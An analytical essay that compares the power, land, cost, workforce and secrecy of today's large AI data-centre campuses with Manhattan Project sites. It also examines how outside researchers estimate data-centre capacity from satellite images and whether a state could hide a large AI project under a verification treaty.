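The ranking gives IT power capacity, the most electricity the computing equipment can draw, whereas Oak Ridge's 269 megawatts was the average used by the whole site, including its town, in August 1945. To make the figures comparable, we first need to add cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others. We then need to convert capacity to average use, which Epoch AI reports is typically 60 to 80 per cent of a data centre's capacity. Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power therefore correspond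 to about 1,150 megawatts of facility capacity (824 × 1.4) and an average draw of 690 to 920 megawatts.

| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power capacity (MW) | – | – | 1,037 | 946 | 824 |
| Facility capacity (MW) | 310 (transmission equipment) | 85 (connected load, reactor areas only) | about 1,240 | about 1,320 | about 1,150 |
| Average draw (MW) | 269 | below 85 | 750 to 1,000 | 800 to 1,060 | 690 to 920 |
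| Land (acres) | nearly 60,000 | about 430,000 | 1,200 | – | 875 to 1,000 |
| Workers during construction | 82,000, including operators | about 50,000 in the builders' camp | – | – | about 3,000 on site in July 2025 |
| Permanent staff | 28,737 (December 1946) | – | more than 1,000 jobs announced | – | 1,000 expected |
| Cost | about $1.3 billion | under $0.8 billion | $39.3 billion | $35.8 billion | $31.2 billion |
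| Build time | about 2½ years to peak demand | about 2 years to first plutonium delivery | 2 years 8 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 5 months |

The wartime costs are in 1940s dollars and include running costs up to the end of 1946. The Hanford figure is an upper limit because it is all the money left after subtracting the shares of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The AI campus costs are Epoch AI's estimates of capital spending, and their build times run from the first land clearing to the current capacity.

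### Megawatts against megawatts

Most of Abilene's power figure is well documented. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts between them. The remaining quarter of the capacity in the table depends on Epoch AI's estimate that the other two buildings, at 103 megawatts each, came into use around the start of November. Epoch AI based that date on an earlier building, which had taken seven months to get from a similar stage of construction to operation.

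Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is too imprecise to rank the three campuses, since New Carlisle's estimate is only 1.26 times Abilene's. The comparison with Oak Ridge is more reliable, because even if Abilene's estimate were 1.4 times too high and the campus used only 60 per cent of its true capacity on average, it would draw about 490 megawatts, almost twice as much as Oak Ridge.

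Colossus 2 gives off as much heat as Hanford's three reactors did at full power (750 megawatts), or slightly more. Large fans and air-cooled chillers pass the heat to the atmosphere, so Colossus 2 does not need a river.

Some AI developers build their own power stations, as the Army did at K-25. Abilene's gas-fired plant can generate 350 megawatts, compared with 238 at K-25, and Oracle has described it as a backup to the grid, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Microsoft is adding two buildings next door with their own 900-megawatt plant. xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

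Microsoft got its site because OpenAI had decided not to expand at Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives several reasons, including failed financing talks. According to one report, the reason was that the electricity supply would not have been ready for about a year. By then Nvidia would have been selling a better generation of chips, and OpenAI would have been filling new buildings with older chips.

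### The share of national electricity

American power stations generated about 31 gigawatts on average during the war. They now generate about 500, a rounded total from Epoch AI, which calls it capacity although it fits the country's average output. Each site's share is its average draw divided by the national total:

| Site | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 269 MW / 31 GW | 0.9% |
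| Hanford reactor areas, 1945 | below 85 MW / 31 GW | below 0.3% |
| New Carlisle, 2026 | 750 to 1,000 MW / 500 GW | 0.15 to 0.20% |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 800 to 1,060 MW / 500 GW | 0.16 to 0.21% |
| Abilene, 2026 | 690 to 920 MW / 500 GW | 0.14 to 0.18% |

Oak Ridge's share of national electricity was at least four times that of any of the three AI campuses, although each campus uses far more electricity than Oak Ridge did. To reach 0.9 per cent today, a campus would have to draw about 4,500 megawatts. The largest campus Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. It would probably draw between 1,600 and 2,200 megawatts on average, or 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of today's national total.

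The industry as a whole is a better match for the nuclear complex of the 1950s. Epoch AI's guide estimated that American AI data centres used about 1 per cent of the country's electricity, and projected that they would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. That would be 4 to 6 per cent of 500 gigawatts, close to the 6.7 per cent of the country's electricity that the Atomic Energy Commission used in 1957. The Commission used most of its electricity at three diffusion plants, whereas the AI industry has dozens of large sites.

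### Paducah and Portsmouth

Developers now plan AI campuses at Paducah and Portsmouth, the former enrichment sites in Kentucky and Ohio. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four federal sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Paducah. Former diffusion plant sites suit data centres largely because both kinds of facility need a very large and steady supply of electricity.

The three American diffusion plants probably each used more power than today's largest AI campuses. Oak Ridge drew about 2,000 megawatts in the late 1950s, and the three together would have needed about 4,600 at their peak in the early 1960s. If Oak Ridge's demand had not changed by then, the other two drew about 2,600 megawatts between them, or 1,300 each if split equally. A campus the size of Colossus 2 would draw 800 to 1,060 megawatts.

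The next generation of campuses would draw more power than the diffusion plants. At 70 per cent average use, a data centre would need about 1,860 megawatts of facility capacity to draw an average of 1,300 megawatts. Epoch AI lists five campuses that should exceed that capacity by the end of 2028, including the completed versions of New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Each would need a far smaller workforce than a diffusion plant.

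### Land and builders

AI campuses are far smaller than the wartime reservations. Abilene covers 875 acres according to Epoch AI, or 1,000 according to Tom's Hardware. New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Both are closer in size to one of Hanford's reactor areas, which covered about 700 acres, than to the whole Hanford site. That site was more than 350 times as large as New Carlisle.

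Data centres need neither a safety zone like Hanford's nor a town like Oak Ridge's, so developers can pack them tightly. Crusoe and Lancium (2026), which developed Abilene, plan a one-gigawatt campus on 270 acres at Childress, Texas, for a customer they have not named. At that density, Oak Ridge's reservation could hold about 220 gigawatts of data centres, equal to more than 40 per cent of average US electricity generation.

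Abilene and New Carlisle reached their present capacity in roughly the time the Army took to bring Oak Ridge to its peak. xAI built Colossus 2 much faster, partly because it started next to an existing building. Companies also measure their speed from different starting points. DataCenterNews reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the opening of those seven buildings to June 2025, 16 months later.

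These times also leave out chipmaking, the hardest part of the AI supply chain. Amazon and Oracle fill their buildings with chips made by other companies, whereas the Army had to build plants around equipment that did not yet work. A fairer comparison with Oak Ridge would include the chip factories.

About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025. Oracle says the project created 9,000 construction jobs, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). Both figures can be right, because workers join and leave during a long project, as they did on the Manhattan Project.

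Even 9,000 is less than a fifth of the population of Hanford's construction camp. The Army built housing for its workers, and neighbours of Oak Ridge could see the new town going up. Abilene's builders mostly had to find housing in an existing city that already had a shortage, so residents can see the workforce's effect on their rent. Texas Public Radio reports that the average rent reached almost $2,600 a month in 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than a year earlier. A local university had more than 100 new students without a place to live and planned to reopen an old residence hall.

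### Operators and researchers

The contrast is much greater after construction ends. Oracle expects 1,000 permanent jobs at Abilene, but Crusoe and Lancium promise only a little over 100 at Childress, which would be almost as large. The difference in size cannot explain the gap in jobs, so Oracle may be counting jobs that the Childress estimate leaves out. The lower number is more typical. Skinner (2026) writes in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that large data centres often employ between a few dozen and a few hundred people.

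Oak Ridge still had 28,737 employees in December 1946, when it drew 212 megawatts, or about 136 employees per megawatt. Abilene would have between one and two, even counting Oracle's 1,000 jobs. The Oak Ridge figure includes people who ran the town, so it overstates how many the plants needed, but town services can't account for a roughly hundredfold difference. A data centre needs fewer people because its computers run largely unattended and it doesn't have to process a dangerous material.

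The people who design AI models usually work in offices far from the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most, so each company is about the same size or somewhat larger, but far smaller than Oak Ridge. These companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff, so their total headcount overstates how many people work on frontier models.

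Headcount also leaves out the work of AI agents, which are AI models that can carry out a series of tasks on a computer. Developers now use them to write code and run experiments. Agents add nothing to the payroll, but they need chips and electricity. As developers rely more on agents, the size of their research staff will become a worse measure of how much research they are doing.

### The money

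At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, as Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate. The same share of the economy in 2025 was about $122 billion. Four companies now spend six times as much. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

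| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |

This averages about $2 billion a day, close to the $2.2 billion that the whole Manhattan Project cost by the end of 1946. Share of GDP is a better comparison, because a 1940s dollar bought far more and the American economy was much smaller then. Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion in 2025. The four companies' spending would be about 2.4 per cent of that, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

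Some of the money is spent on things other than AI, and some is spent outside the United States. Amazon also builds warehouses, and in the third quarter only about two-thirds of its capital spending was for AWS, its cloud computing business. Taking a third off Amazon's total for the year still leaves the four companies spending more than five times $122 billion. The total also excludes SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

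Most of an AI company's capital spending goes on equipment that wears out quickly. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips after it finishes the buildings.

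The cost of an individual campus is less certain than the companies' totals. Epoch AI's estimates for all three campuses come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, which suggests that it calculated cost from power. If so, any error in the power estimate carries over into the cost. DataCenterNews puts Amazon's investment at New Carlisle at $11 billion, little more than a quarter of Epoch AI's $39.3 billion, but that figure may leave out most of the chips.

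Unlike the wartime Army, which hid the purpose of its spending from most of Congress, these companies have to publish their capital spending every three months, and investors react to it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $500 billion of its market value in one day after its October results, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Investors were responding to slower growth in its search business as well as to AI spending.

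### Many sites, many firms, many customers

Oak Ridge received about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, but no single campus dominates AI. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres around the world, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity. New Carlisle has about 7 per cent of the IT power, and the three largest campuses together have 19 per cent. These totals are incomplete because small data centres are harder to find.

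One campus can also involve several companies and more than one programme. At Abilene, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI has more than half a dozen other sites under development across the United States. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI also develops competing models, so the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 cannot all count towards any one company's programme.

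Separate data centres can also work together. According to DataCenterNews, Amazon has linked New Carlisle to other American sites through fast networks, partly because it is difficult to supply and cool so many chips in one place. The Army also divided its work between sites, but data centres can often take over work from one another, whereas K-25 could not have done Hanford's job.

Most of the spending pays for services to customers. Chittum reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that Microsoft's grew by 48 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Customers use some of this cloud capacity for ordinary storage and software, and some to run already-trained AI models. The Manhattan Project's plants had one customer and supplied one kind of product, so nearly all their footprint served the bomb. Only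 part of a data centre's footprint is used to develop the next frontier model, and its power capacity does not show how large that part is.

### How large could a national AI project be?

In November 2024 an advisory commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Berg and Ho estimated how large such a project could be by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, combine the private sector's AI chips, and spend a share of GDP comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme at its peak.

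Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate how large a training run the project could carry out. The first assumed that the project would spend the same share of GDP as Apollo, 0.8 per cent or about $244 billion a year, for three years. If most of that went on chips, running them for 100 days would allow about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. The second extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, which implied the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and two years ahead of the existing trend.

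The five AI data centres with the most computing capacity in late 2026 together have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the project's 27 million. No single company could put together enough capacity for such a project from its current campuses.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. Abilene has about 810 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 27 million would need about 22 gigawatts. Chips installed in 2027 should be more efficient than Abilene's, which would reduce the difference. But Berg and Ho also assumed a utilisation of 0.4 and, judging by their result, seem to have multiplied the power by it. A chip performing 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum operations can still draw most of its full power. Without that reduction, their method would give about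 18.5 gigawatts (7.4 / 0.4).

The amount of power needed affects where the project could be built. Berg and Ho thought that one location could receive 7.4 gigawatts, because American companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, much as the Manhattan Project used its top wartime priority rating. At 18.5 gigawatts, the project would need more than twice that new gas capacity, so it would probably have to spread its chips over several sites or use fewer of them.

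Money is no longer the main obstacle. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about three times the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho imagined, although it covers much more than chips for AI training. A government project could also combine the chips the companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing capacity and advance progress by about a year. It would also take chips away from the customers who now use them.

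They give several reasons why a project might fall short. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start one, but could also cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. Buying so many chips at once could raise their price. Developers would need time for smaller experiments before attempting such a large training run, and more chips might not shorten that work much.

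## What can outsiders see of today's AI data centres?

Most of the published power figures for individual AI campuses come from Epoch AI, which works them out from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its public database began with 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now covers 96 worldwide.

The estimates depend heavily on cooling equipment, because it usually stands outdoors. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power and that cooling is a useful guide to it. Kurchatov similarly worried that steam could reveal his plutonium plant.

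### Finding a site

The first lead is often a news report or a company announcement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and then searched satellite images of the county. They found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

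Analysts can tell an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, show cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller, which they usually have to buy.

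The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* expresses less confidence that unknown sites can be found this way, because the buildings can look too generic. The two accounts are compatible, since Epoch AI already knew which county or business park to search. The Federation's study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's figures, because its author had worked on the database and left the capacity calculations to Epoch AI.

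The study is more useful on construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images also made its original plan to open between July and September look impossible.

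### From chillers to chips

Once analysts have identified the cooling units, they estimate how much heat each one can remove. Epoch AI does this with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The next step is:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

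The overhead is there because the units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts can then estimate the number of chips:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Colossus 2 in Memphis is a good test of outside estimates because its owner later published figures for it. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers and judged they could support 200 megawatts. The chips were Nvidia B200s, which are rated at 1,200 watts each in this type of server. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the other computing equipment.

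| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Chillers in the image | 121 |
| IT power they could support | about 200 MW |
| IT power per chip (1,200 × 1.74) | about 2,090 W |
| Chips (200 million / 2,090) | about 96,000 |
| H100-equivalents, at 2.53 per chip | about 242,000 |

In an investor filing, SpaceX said the first group of chips at Colossus 2 had approximately 110,000 chips and used 210 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes the 210 megawatts covers only the servers and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts of IT power. It puts the chips at 278,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate from the chillers was therefore about 16 per cent too low for power and 13 per cent too low for chips.

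Epoch AI's published entry uses the company's numbers, and uses the images to check them and to estimate when the chips started running. Its later figure of 946 megawatts also depends on the filing, which described an expansion that would bring the servers to at least 830 megawatts (830 × 1.14 = 946). By June 2026, the cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power.

The gas turbines are another check. Cleanview estimated from mid-May satellite images that there were 59 of them, with a combined capacity of about 1,300 megawatts. That is close to the 1,320 megawatts that Colossus 2 would need for its computers, cooling and other equipment.

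Outsiders can also use satellite images to correct an owner's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk was describing Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt site, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

### How far out the estimates can be

The cooling model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values that Epoch AI could find. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same data. The broader margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is a safer guide. The product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

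Epoch AI's model closely matched permit data for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The model's estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building.

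For these reasons the researchers use several kinds of evidence where they can. They had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, including the substations, gas turbines and company reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

Analysts also have to decide whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready. Sometimes satellite images provide better evidence. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a campus in Inner Mongolia, coloured smears on the cooling fans suggest that they were turning. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers were further clues.

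Huawei's campus also shows why power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,100 watts each. The figure for Colossus 2 is about 850 watts. An analyst who measured the Huawei site's power correctly but assumed it had Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. American analysts had the same trouble with Soviet diffusion plants.

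Analysts rarely see the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not readily show the type or number of chips. Counting the chillers at Colossus 2 gave a good estimate of the number, which partly answers this objection. But the calculation relied on other sources that had already identified the chips.

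### Code names and shell companies

Companies try hardest to stay unnoticed before construction begins. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* describes their methods. A developer may buy land through a newly formed company with an unfamiliar name and give the project a code name such as Project Sail or Project Louie. Planning documents may call the data centre "light industrial", "data processing" or a "technology campus". Some developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that stop them naming the company during negotiations.

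These practices can have ordinary commercial reasons. A landowner who learns that Amazon or Google wants a field will ask for more money. Many local zoning rules also predate large data centres and have no category for them, so "light industrial" may be the only term that fits. But residents can't object to a data centre if they don't know anyone is proposing one.

Project Sail, in Coweta County, Georgia, began with a request to rezone rural land for light industrial use. The public first associated it with a firm called Atlas Development. The property company Prologis is now developing it as a nine-building campus with more than four million square feet of floor space.

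The Army used the same kind of plain name for the Clinton Engineer Works, but it needed to hide the site's purpose until the bomb was ready. A company worried about land prices needs secrecy only until it has bought the land.

A data centre also has to leave public records. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so it normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number and size of the generators. Environmental permit documents in Indiana showed that Project Louie would have six buildings. Property records show who bought the land, company registers may link an unknown buyer to other projects, and utility regulators may hold plans for new power lines.

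Other projects come to light through leaks. Flatwater Free Press' *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln* described a plan that Google had not made public. Its reporters had obtained documents from a private meeting of a Nebraska public power district and had agreed not to identify their source. The documents named Google, a pipeline company and the company that would supply Google's power.

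Photographs can show what a company leaves out of its permit applications. By the Federation's account, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, and xAI began removing the extra ones after complaints. The local authorities later approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

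### The chips that nobody has located

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, up from about 15 per cent when it began. The true figure could plausibly be between 30 and 79 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the chips at known sites with the total that manufacturers have sold. Physicists used a similar subtraction to estimate Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85. In both cases the remainder indicates roughly how much is missing but not where it is.

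Much of the missing capacity is probably not secret. The researchers concentrate on large sites and mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024. But they acknowledge that some sites, especially those below 100 megawatts, do not appear in any news report or database. A small data centre can also occupy part of an existing building, without the features that make a large campus recognisable from above.

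If the chips missing from the database used as much power per unit of computing capacity as those in it, they would need about 18 gigawatts of IT power (15.1 / 0.46 − 15.1). That would fill around 180 sites of 100 megawatts each, so data centres too small to attract much attention could together hold a large amount of computing capacity.

### Who is using the computers, and for what?

Even when analysts know a building's size and owner, they may not know who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks this as speculative. Google owns the chips and could instead be using them for another part of its business or renting them to customers.

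A data centre can also change users without any visible change to the building. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of the world's larger data centres, with about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records no major changes at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some solar panels nearby. Outsiders learned of the new user because Anthropic announced the agreement.

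Outsiders find it even harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training a model, answering customers' questions and running an experiment all turn electricity into heat, and no known gas or other effluent distinguishes them. Thermal images, which the Federation's study suggests using more, can show that a building is operating but not what software it is running.

A very large training run can also be short. If Colossus 2 used all its chips at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, it could repeat the computation for Grok 4 in about a week (5 × 10^26 / (2.2 × 10^21 × 0.4) = 570,000 seconds). It could then go back to serving customers, and a satellite image taken the following week would look much the same.

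Analysts have tried to fill this gap with company records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use, but its figures combine research, training and services to customers. The estimate for OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Separating final training runs from other research requires more financial information. Epoch AI attempted this for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using their reported spending on computing.

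### Models that outsiders cannot measure

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run in a summary on its website. It also reported there that the computation used to train leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year. Some other figures in the summary were out of date, so Epoch AI may not have revised the entry. But at least one developer had probably carried out a larger run since Grok 4's release more than a year earlier, given how many chips developers had added.

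For some of the leading models of 2026, outsiders have had to rely on informal guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud took about 10^27 operations each, twice as many as Grok 4. The calculation assumes that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. These are reasonable assumptions about what the companies could have done, but none is an observation of either training run.

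A better estimate of the computation would still leave the model's ability uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than that for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development had nevertheless risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An outsider might therefore have wrongly inferred a larger training run from the extra spending, or a worse model from the smaller run.

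Outsiders can also miss a new model completely while its developer is already using it. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at Abilene. Later that month, the press reported that a model called Spud had finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, but the public could not yet use it.

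Before a company releases a model, its staff can use it to write code or run experiments, and outsiders would be unable to tell this work from ordinary customer traffic. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April, outsiders tried to work out from its price and timing whether it was Spud.

### Is this harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project?

Epoch AI bases its claim that AI is "substantially harder" to keep secret mainly on satellite images of cooling equipment. It also points out that building a large data centre takes thousands of workers from several organisations, and that vetting them all is difficult.

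The need for builders does not distinguish AI data centres from the Manhattan Project, which about half a million people worked on. The argument about satellites is stronger, but it is mostly about what observers can now do. A modern satellite would easily have found Oak Ridge, with its power station and enormous coal yard, but Germany had no satellites and no public database of air-quality permits to search.

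Today's companies also do much less to hide a running plant than the Army did. Oracle tells its investors how many buildings it has delivered, and SpaceX published the number of chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's success in finding these sites is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could find one that a state was determined to hide.

Epoch AI is right about the data centres companies are building now. Outsiders can find most of the largest campuses, watch them grow and estimate their power well enough to catch a large exaggeration. They know much less about the models inside. American aircraft collected airborne proof of the first Soviet bomb five days after its test, but training a model releases no such evidence. Unless someone leaks the news, the developer can choose when the public finds out about a new model.

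## Could a state hide a large AI project?

A state could almost certainly hide an AI project that used a few hundred chips, but would find it very hard to hide a new campus the size of Colossus 2. Projects between these sizes are harder to judge. Researchers have studied them mainly to learn whether governments in a hypothetical treaty to limit AI development could find a data centre that another member had failed to declare.

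*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares facilities of four sizes. The last column of the table shows how long each would need to repeat the computation for Grok 4. These times are scaled from the earlier estimate of about a week for Colossus 2, which has some 1.1 million H100-equivalents (946 MW / 850 W).

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
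|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant beside a small building | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | Roughly one of Abilene's eight buildings | 10 weeks |

The power figures are approximate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows 150 to 200 megawatts for networking equipment and denser chips.

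### Power records and satellite images

A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less electricity after hours. Analysts with access to a power company's records could look for that pattern, but a search for 10-megawatt loads would also turn up many other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Large hospitals, smelters, paper mills and chip factories can have similar loads. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

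A state could refuse access to its grid records. Analysts would then have to estimate a site's power use from outside, as Charles Reeves did for Verkh-Neyvinsk. His margin of error was 150 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 H100s would need on Scher and Thiergart's figure. A state could also generate the power itself. Private power stations are already common at AI campuses, so finding one would be little evidence of a secret project.

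Satellites can look for data centres without the state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for detecting data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower would make it stand out, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of many ordinary buildings.

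The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They also assume that nobody has tried to disguise the building. In a search of a whole country, the program's usefulness would depend heavily on how many factories it wrongly identified as data centres.

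Infrared images could help to show whether a suspected data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. But ordinary servers also run all day, and non-AI computing used more than 80 per cent of data centre power when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

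Intercepting communications is also of limited use, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little of it to be visible from outside.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. New AI chips depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors could watch fewer than 20 factories and follow each chip to its data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with a worldwide register of chips and a documented chain of custody.

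Investigators could also track purchases of other data centre equipment, such as chillers and generators, but these are likely to be less informative because hospitals and factories buy them too. AI chips are the closest equivalent in a data centre to the calcium from Bitterfeld, which no ordinary industry bought in such quantities.

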